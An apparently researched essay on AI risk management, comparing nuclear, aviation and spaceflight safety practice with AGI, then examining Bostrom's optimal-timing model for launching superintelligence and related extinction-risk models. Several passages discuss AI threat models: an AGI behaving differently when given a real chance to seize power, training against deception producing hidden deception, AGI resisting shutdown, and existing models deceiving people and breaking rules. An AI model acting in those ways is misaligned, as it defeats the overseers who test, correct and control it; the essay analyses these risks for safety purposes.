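*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes two kinds of analysis that nuclear regulators ask for. In one, engineers assume that a severe accident, such as a sudden loss of cooling water, happens at the same time as the failure of the most important safety system for that accident. They have to show that the reactor would survive, however unlikely the combination is.

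In the second, they try to list every plausible accident and add up the probabilities. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a safety system failing and traces which faults in its parts could cause that. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that end in core damage. A full analysis can cover thousands of sequences.

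Aircraft manufacturers also combine strict rules with probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, and no single failure in a system may be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies the second rule even to structural parts within systems. Manufacturers usually meet that rule through redundancy. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 flights, and either can do the job alone, both should fail together only once in 10 billion flights.

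That calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. The shuttle had four identical main computers running the same program, which protected it against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. NASA therefore added a fifth, independent computer that could land the shuttle. A separate team also tested the software as a suspicious customer would. This team and others found unexpected errors at that late stage only about six times in the programme's history. Feynman thought the software checks were excellent and warned against cutting them back to save money, as managers had suggested.

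Regulators can set strict requirements even where nobody can calculate the probability of failure. Evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the chance of each failure, so the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for some emergency evacuation equipment. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, bases certification on measurements and tests that other people can check, and does not accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them. It also separates responsibility for design, for materials, and for construction and testing. A regulator could set similar requirements for AI without waiting for a trustworthy estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

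These industries also learn from small failures. American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes and near misses to a NASA system, and reactor operators must report certain events to the NRC. Such reports correct risk models that would otherwise be too optimistic. The first full reactor study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. They think the study properly covered only the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima. Operators at Three Mile Island had inadequate instruments, and operators at Chernobyl made errors of a kind that risk models did not include.

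AI developers cannot easily copy these industries' risk models. People designed the parts of a reactor, so engineers can say what each one does and what happens if it breaks. Developers produce a frontier model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, and they understand the result only partly. Touzet and colleagues conclude that this opacity is an obstacle to the firm guarantees that other industries give about their worst accidents, and they call for research into provably safe AI systems. They add that most published estimates of AI risk measure what an AI model can do, which is only one of the inputs a risk model needs.

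### Why testing alone is not enough

A developer who does not understand a system can still test it many times. Suppose the system has a probability p of failing in each trial. The probability that it gets through N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

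A developer would need about 30 million trials with no failures to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, the crude limit Price suggests for AI. Before the *Challenger* disaster, the shuttle program had flown 24 times without a loss. That record could only rule out a risk above about 12% per flight, so it was consistent with the engineers' figure, the managers' figure, and the 1 in 12 that NASA calculated decades later.

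Testing cannot practically show that aircraft software is reliable enough. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion per hour would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years, and the clock would restart after every significant change to the program. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on the output. Experiments had shown that programmers who work separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions fail independently enough would take about as much testing as before.

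Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is and watches it run for t hours without a failure. For that observer, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is only about 50%, and the chance that it will run another s hours is t/(t + s). After 10,000 hours without a failure, the observer could be 99.9% confident that the program will survive a ten-hour flight, which is far below what airliners need. Much greater confidence would have to come from something other than the tests.

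AI developers have one advantage in that they can run a model millions of times quite cheaply, but the 3/N rule requires the trials to be independent and representative. A million runs of one model on similar tasks are not independent evidence if they all share the same hidden flaw. Developers also can't safely give an AI a real opportunity to seize power, so they have to test it without one. If it would behave differently when it had a real opportunity, those tests don't give an upper limit for the risk that matters most.

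Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the conditions a system was tested in and those it is used in. Lohn points out that developers usually test an AI system on examples from the same source as its training data, whereas real use brings situations that neither set contains. He also shows that an hourly target is demanding for a system that acts quickly. The most lenient numerical level in aviation is less than one error in 1,000 hours, and an AI that classifies ten images a second would have to be right 99.999997% of the time to meet it.

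### Achiam and Byrnes

In 2021, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticized people who worry about existential risk from AI for rejecting other engineers' established safety practices wholesale, calling this "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. The next year he complained that almost nobody in the field wanted to write a proper specification, which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much error was acceptable.

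Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher, counts himself among the people Achiam was criticising. He used to be a physicist at an engineering firm, where his colleagues worked on guidance systems for nuclear missiles and on a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes how such teams work:

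1. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about.
2. They know what conditions it will face, including temperature, vibration and deliberate attack.
3. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, and to predict what happens if a part fails.
4. They compare these predictions with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce a lot of measurements as well as a pass or a fail, so a mismatch can reveal something that nobody had thought of.
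5. They run realistic full-scale tests if they can.
6. They check every stage of construction, and their organisation investigates faults and near misses.

The Parker team could not try out its sensor in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

Byrnes thinks that AGI fails at the first step. He imagines someone who wants an AGI to make money the way Jeff Bezos did, by starting and running a company. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because he and his employees only invented it years later. An AGI in the same position would be valuable because nobody would have to tell it what to do. It would be carrying out plans that nobody has thought of yet, in a world that may have changed a great deal, and much too fast for people to check its decisions.

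One possible answer is to specify only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a clever AGI that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough, and the real problem is building an AGI that reliably obeys it. Nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably follow either the letter or the spirit of rules.

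He may be too dismissive of specifications. One commenter on his post notes that AI companies already write long ones for their current models, covering requests for medical advice or help with bioweapons, and that these get longer as the models improve. Testers need a specification to know what counts as a failure before they can count failures. But a longer specification does not show that a model will follow it in unfamiliar conditions.

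Byrnes's argument centres on distribution shift. Developers can test an AGI safely while it has little power, but there may eventually be millions of AGIs that think very fast, keep learning, invent new technologies and could take permanent control if they wanted to. Byrnes thinks no safe test could resemble that situation closely enough. As with the Parker sensor, the first real use would have to go well, because nobody could try again if it went badly.

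This is why he still thinks AGI needs an equivalent of high-reliability engineering, though he has argued that the usual version cannot apply. The practices on his list are the only way he knows to make a system work the first time in very new conditions. He suggests that the specification and tests for AGI would probably concern its motives rather than its individual actions. He admits that he doesn't know how to do this, and says that nobody is close. He thinks Achiam's criticism should be aimed at OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI, which mostly lack the ability, the culture and the time for such work, and often the desire.

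### Can reliable parts make AGI safe?

Another commenter objected that Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. The commenter argued that car engineers don't have to solve every problem that cars cause for society, and that AI engineers could similarly make narrow components very reliable, for example by making a single response from a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time.

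Byrnes answered that this was like engineering a car on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The car might be 99.99% reliable there but useless at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, doing a particular thing dependably in a particular situation, from robustness, continuing to work when the situation changes. He accepts that language models can be made very reliable, but says that despite years of work, nobody has made one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

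Another suggestion is that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre were aligned, they might keep the others in check, just as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. But copies of one model would probably go wrong in the same circumstances, leaving few aligned ones to intervene. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with separately written programs.

Reliable components are more useful if people keep the AI in the conditions they tested. Some other commenters proposed AIs that only write mathematical proofs, or a physically separate switch that can cut the power to a data centre. Engineers could make such a switch very dependable without understanding the AI at all, although someone would still have to know when to use it. But limiting AI in this way would mean giving up the AGI that runs companies by itself, and Byrnes thinks the financial incentive to build one is enormous.

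### Learning by gradual deployment

Many AI researchers think it is too early to demand safety in this way. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared it to someone in 1925 insisting on an urgent plan to make long-distance passenger jets safe. Nobody could have done the work, because the turbojet did not exist. Jets later became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering and repeated improvement, and LeCun expected the same for AI. He also argued that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for an AI smarter than a house cat. AI has advanced so far since then that this point is much weaker, but the argument for repeated improvement does not depend on it.

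Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A company would give an AI power over important decisions only after it had performed well on less important ones. An AI that took its instructions too literally, or lacked common sense, would fail these earlier tests. Narayanan and Kapoor also think much of the protection should come from outside the model, for instance from ordinary computer security and limits on what an AI can access. They want society to get better at withstanding and recovering from accidents, since it cannot foresee them all.

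Rockets offer some support for this view. Benjamin and colleagues found that for several launch vehicles, the chance of losing one halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed the cause of each failure as soon as they found it. The American Thor rocket failed on five of its ten launches in its first year. Engineers replaced Thor's unreliable parts in its successor, Delta, which had few unexpected problems left. Even extensive analysis beforehand probably would not have found all those faults.

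Feynman describes how engineers normally develop a jet engine. They test the materials first, then parts such as bearings, and only then the complete engine. By that stage they understand it well enough to find and fix most of the remaining faults. NASA had the shuttle's main engine built all at once, and its faults were expensive to trace. Developers build frontier models more like the shuttle engine, so they may learn less from repeated improvement than jet engine makers did.

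For gradual deployment to make AGI safe, four things would have to be true.

**Failures would have to be visible.** The former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures, like a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, like a flat spare in the boot. Operators can learn from evident failures but may discover hidden ones only in an emergency. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

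**Early failures would have to be small enough to survive.** Lohn notes that companies can release a few self-driving cars in one area and watch what happens, but this approach is less useful for nuclear power, where a single accident can affect a huge area. Today's AI is mostly closer to the cars. An AGI that could copy itself widely or resist being switched off would be even less suited to this approach than a reactor.

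**The lessons would have to apply to the next system.** Delta was safer because it was so similar to Thor. Byrnes doubts that AGI would resemble its predecessors enough. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first detonating one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. If only bombs above a certain size would ignite it, the smaller tests can't show that the full-size bomb is safe. The comparison is probably too pessimistic for AI, since weaker models already deceive people and break rules in ways that researchers can study. But developers may fix those faults without learning how a model behaves once it has the power to take over.

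**People would have to act on the warnings.** NASA kept flying the shuttle despite many warnings from its O-rings. Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk fell substantially only after disasters like *Challenger* and *Columbia* had made the causes of that risk obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people decide how much power to give an AI, so they can deploy it gradually and withhold power until they have good reason to trust it. That is a good answer if companies and governments wait, and if the AI cannot gain power any other way. But Byrnes doubts that AI companies have the culture or the time for rigorous engineering, and the financial incentive he describes gives them a reason not to wait.

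## Bostrom's case for accepting high risk

Safety standards like those for colliders and airliners mostly treat doing nothing as safe. If physicists cancel an experiment, the world loses some knowledge, but nobody dies. Delaying AGI could do much more harm if AGI would help scientists cure the diseases that kill most people. About 170,000 people die every day, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped repair RHIC's safety argument, thinks anyone deciding how long to delay AGI has to take those deaths into account.

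In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone. He argues that people now alive could still gain from taking that risk, even if it is high, because without superintelligence nearly all of them will die within a few decades. He also posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and answered some objections there.

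### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, which he prefers to several writers' comparison with Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease might live for several more months without an operation. The risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works, the patient gains many years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die while waiting.

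Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. This excludes future generations, who are central to his earlier work on extinction. He told one critic that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

In his simplest model, someone launches superintelligence either now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

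(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%

If people gained only 20 years, with 60 left instead of 40, the limit would drop to 33%. Bostrom says the 97% figure is only the risk level below which life expectancy would rise, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading.

The general condition also allows for a better life as well as a longer one:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

Here m0 is an individual's yearly risk of death without AGI, and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. The limit would be 50% if life became twice as good without getting longer, and 67% if people also gained 20 years.

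### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and p falls at a proportional rate r. A person who launches now can expect (1 − p)/m1 more years of life. A person who waits for a very short time dt and then launches can expect

dt + (1 − m0 dt) × (1 − p + rp dt)/m1

The first term is the time lived during the wait. The first bracket is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the slightly better chance that the launch succeeds. Subtracting one expectation from the other, and ignoring terms in dt², waiting is better if

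m1 + rp > m0(1 − p)

or, rearranged,

p > (m0 − m1)/(r + m0)

So people should wait while the risk is above this level and launch once the risk reaches it. This threshold depends on how much is lost by waiting as well as on the size of the disaster.

Bostrom gets there by another route in his Appendix A. If p0 is the risk at the start, he writes the life expectancy from a launch after t years as

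E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time,

t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

which is exactly when the falling risk p0 e^(−rt) reaches the threshold above.

Take an initial risk of 50% that falls at 10% a year, with m0 = 1/40 and m1 = 1/1,400. The threshold is

(0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.1 + 0.025) ≈ 19%

and the risk reaches it after about nine and a half years. By then about 21% of the people alive at the start would have died of other causes. Each person would have a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% for an immediate launch, and life expectancy would be about 900 years instead of 700. Bostrom's own figure is 9.4 years, because he treats 10% as the total fall over a year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5%.

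The table gives his best waiting times for a range of assumptions.

| Fall in risk per year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

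(One entry is a correction. Bostrom's table has 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but a LessWrong commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

These thresholds are far higher than those in the earlier cases. If the risk fell by 10% a year, it would take about 154 years to drop from 50% to Price's crude limit of 1 in 10 million, and nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then. Someone who cares only about people alive today has little reason to wait that long.

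But waiting somewhat longer than the best time lowers life expectancy only a little. The same commenter considered an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The best launch time is after eight months, when the risk is still about 19% and life expectancy is 1,120 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

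### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom then adds other things people may care about. The table shows how the case with a 50% initial risk and 10% yearly progress changes as he adds them one at a time.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None (years of life only) | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
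| Life after AGI is twice as good | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting means that people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Here it only modestly changes how long to wait, but it greatly affects the choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth less than twice as much as 40, and the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. But if life after AGI is much better than life now, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

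A better life after AGI justifies a shorter wait, but only up to a point. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, people with a 3% annual discount rate should wait while the risk is above about 34%, even if life after AGI would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that life.

The last row accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He uses a measure of this caution from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would still be quite bold. Leaving discounting aside, a person with 40 years left would toss a coin between dying at once and living about 102 more years. Plenty of people would surely refuse, and nobody has experience of choosing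 between lives of 40 and 1,400 years.

Giving priority to the worst off would probably bring the launch forward, though Bostrom does not calculate by how much. The old and the sick cannot wait long, and people with hard lives have less to lose. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The opposite result follows if a life is complete at about 70, so that dying at 30 is a tragedy but living to 300 is not much better than living to 70. Then the young have the strongest claim, an early launch mostly endangers them, and the best wait is much longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up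 at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Fast development, then a short pause

The calculations so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety progress would be faster once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with safety work. He assumes that the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year before AGI. Once developers have AGI but have not yet released it widely, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for nearly four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that.

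If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, and the slower of the two middle rates applied, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 26%. If AGI were five years away and the risk were 20%, a decision-maker who could speed up development would skip all five years and then pause for 1.3 years, because time spent with the finished system improves safety more than time spent beforehand. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

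The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rates. Most of the pauses in his table last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which he assumed progress would slow. The 70% rate is also doubtful if Byrnes is right that no safe test could closely resemble an AGI's real use.

In another version, developers do not know the risk and use tests to learn about it. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and a system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time. Developers release systems that keep passing and hold back those that keep failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results let developers launch sooner. Expected benefits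 rise in both. But the tests help only if dangerous systems fail them more often. Bostrom adds that decision-makers must also be willing and able to act on the results.

A pause also needs someone who can carry it out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, less than the 1.3 years that often comes out best in his model. A longer pause would need an agreement between competitors or government action, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, work might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. One commenter objected that several of these are failures to achieve a pause, and so do not count against a pause that works.

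### Would people live for 1,400 years?

Bostrom told a commenter that he had chosen the figure "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. The choice has little effect on the timing. In the steady-progress case, even an infinite lifespan would raise the threshold only from 19.4% to 20%, because people should mainly try to maximise their chance of reaching the new era. A much smaller gain, from 40 remaining years to 60, would lower the threshold to about 7% and make the best wait 20 years.

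The average also doesn't show who would get the treatment. If only 1% of people received 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never would fall from 97% to about 25%.

Bostrom's model assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary from February 2026, describes some outcomes as worse than extinction, such as the permanent and total victory of a person's political enemies. If failure could leave people in lasting misery, they should accept less risk. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable probability of misalignment would be higher than that of extinction.

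### Does waiting make AGI safer?

The results depend on r, the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. With no progress, the threshold returns to 97%, so people should launch at once unless disaster is almost certain. At 1% a year, they should still launch immediately at a risk of 50%. Oddly, people with no hope for safety research should therefore often launch sooner than those with some hope. This follows from counting only people alive now, who gain nothing from slow improvement they will not live to see.

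The model also assumes that risk falls with time, however the time is used. In practice, a delay without testing or repairs would achieve very little. If more verification effort cut the risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait for an initial risk of 50% would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 3.4%. So even people who accept all of Bostrom's other premises have a strong reason to want much more safety work, because they would get a longer life sooner and with less chance of dying in the attempt.

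### Other ways to live longer

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the steady-progress threshold would fall from 19% to about 8%, and the best wait would rise to nearly 18 years.

Bostrom considers an extreme version, in which the background death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI becomes available. If the risk is 50%, AGI is available today and later progress follows the slower rate, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of only 1.5% a year. He also suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch AGI in 50 years, since most of them would still be alive.

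Several commenters asked why Bostrom gave no probability for such a breakthrough when he had modelled safety progress in so much detail. Some also mentioned cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to delay AGI. He thought there was a fair chance that existing preservation methods work, but almost nobody uses them. Progress against ageing has been slow, and new treatments would take time to reach most of the world. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed this up, and saw that as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He still did not supply a probability, so his main tables assume that no other route to a much longer life will open up.

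### Consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. The driver asks first, so the passenger can decline, and does, just as a heart patient can refuse an operation.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to the paper, Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that Bostrom would get it, and guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey of such preferences.

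Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection on LessWrong that Bostrom's version of the surgery leaves the decision to a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that patients who make the final decision themselves may still want someone to analyse their options, and that his analysis does not depend on who decides. He also expected that the real decision would probably not be made through the most legitimate process. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not meet Häggström's demand.

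Consent is especially important here because a single launch would affect everyone. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress on safety, a person with five years to live should want to launch at once, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Any launch date would therefore expose some people to a risk that is against their interests.

Another commenter pointed out that the simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the lottery would also give survivors and victims very unequal lives.

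People who would die during a delay have not agreed to it either. One reader argued that a government that blocked a cure would harm patients, while others replied that losing a future benefit is different from being harmed. Häggström's rule favours delay whenever a majority has not agreed to go ahead. The best defence of this rule is probably that people can end a delay whenever they like but cannot undo a launch.

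Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration anyway, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Within days, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026).

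Decision-makers may also have unusually strong personal reasons to hurry. The February commentary notes that many Western politicians are old, so they would have more to gain from an early launch than most of the people they govern. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would make sense for humanity as a whole.

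## Weighing delay and spending when future generations count

People who expect to die within 40 years have a personal reason to accept a risky AGI launch. If AGI arrives a century late, everyone now alive will miss it, but later generations can still enjoy the benefits for as long as civilization lasts. If a launch causes extinction, those generations will never exist. People who count future generations therefore usually want a much lower risk and will wait longer for it. How long they will wait depends on what else might wipe out humanity in the meantime.

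### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom published the best-known version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), 23 years before his paper on people now alive. The paper begins with what looks like a case for hurrying. Bostrom supposes that advanced technology could one day support 10 billion people around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10 trillion stars, so every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

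But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. If the future could last L years, a delay of D years loses D/L of its value. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains 1% of its value. The two are equal when

D = 0.01 × L

For a future of a billion years, D is 10 million years. Bostrom therefore says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should focus on reducing existential risk.

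The argument favors delay only if it reduces the risk, and a permanent ban on advanced technology would itself count as an existential catastrophe, so this is not a proposal for a ten-million-year pause. Many people also reject the premise that failing to create happy people is a loss like cutting lives short. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that the argument implies people alive today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk, so they think democratic governments cannot base policy on it.

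The calculation also depends on humanity having a very long future. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and a percentage point of risk reduction would be worth only 10 years of delay. Bostrom's much larger figure therefore requires the yearly risk to fall almost to zero at some point, which AGI might bring about.

### AGI as protection against other dangers

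Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war, counter new bioweapons and predict the consequences of major decisions. He expects that without it, existential risk will grow as people develop other powerful technologies. Waiting therefore carries what philosophers call a state risk, the danger of remaining in a vulnerable situation, while launching carries a transition risk, the danger of getting out of it.

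Some economists think this favours speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on protection. They find that it may be best to grow faster and get through this period sooner, as Jones (2025) explains in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* That makes sense if most of the danger comes from the time spent in this period, but less so if hurrying makes the transition itself more dangerous, which is the main worry about AGI.

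It is also unclear how much protection AGI would provide, because the same abilities could make other dangers worse. Jones imagines a data centre full of expert AI biochemists inventing a virus ten times as deadly and contagious as smallpox. Better vaccines or arms control could lower the background risk without AGI, which would weaken the case for an early launch.

### When to launch

Binder's 2021 model shows how to weigh the two kinds of risk. Humanity faces a constant background risk h of extinction each year. If developers launch a superintelligence, it kills everyone with probability p, which starts at p0 and falls at a rate r as safety research continues. A successful launch ends the background risk for good. The only goal is for humanity to survive, and the chance of surviving a wait of t years followed by a launch is

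S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))

As in Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the benefit of waiting a little longer, rp a year, equals the cost. Here the cost is h(1 − p) a year, since the background risk only matters if the launch would have succeeded:

rp = h(1 − p), which gives p = h/(r + h)

The yearly risk to civilization replaces an individual's yearly risk of death. The individual risk is 2.5% for an average person in Bostrom's model, which is why the threshold there is so much higher.

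Suppose h is 0.1% a year, r is 10% and the initial launch risk is 50%. The threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the launch risk takes about 39 years to fall that far. Launching then gives humanity about a 95% overall chance of survival, versus 80% if developers launched after nine and a half years, the best time for people now alive. But about 62% of the people alive at the start would die of ordinary causes during the longer wait, compared with 21% during the shorter one.

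A higher background risk shortens the wait. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Background risk per year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.3% | 2.9% | 28 years | 89% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 17 years | 77% |

The wait is longer if AGI provides only partial protection. If it halved a background risk of 0.1% instead of ending it, and the aim were to make civilization last as long as possible on average, the threshold would fall to 0.5% and the best wait would be 46 years. If it gave no protection, this reason to launch would disappear.

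The model also assumes that safety research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for decades, but researchers may run out of things to learn from weaker models. Suppose the risk falls at 10% a year for ten years and then stops falling until someone builds a more capable system. The risk would stay at about 18%, and waiting longer would only add background risk. The best choice in the model would be to launch after ten years, with an 81% chance of survival. If progress instead slowed to 1% a year, it would be worth waiting another 70 years, but that would raise the chance of survival only to 84%.

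Binder also points out that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch no matter how dangerous the system is, because otherwise extinction is certain in the long run. This conclusion assumes that only superintelligence can make the world safe. If people could gradually reduce the other risks without it, they might do better never to launch a very dangerous system.

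### Growth against extinction

Binder considers only survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. In his simplest model, using advanced AI increases everyone's consumption by 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society decides how many years to use it.

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

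v < g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Since g/δ is 10, society should use the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

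How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that the benefits of wealth diminish faster. If a standard measure of risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the AI carried a 2% yearly risk, g/δ would be only 5, and society should never use it at either level of risk aversion.

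In a second model, society either launches AI now or never does, and all the extinction risk comes at launch. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
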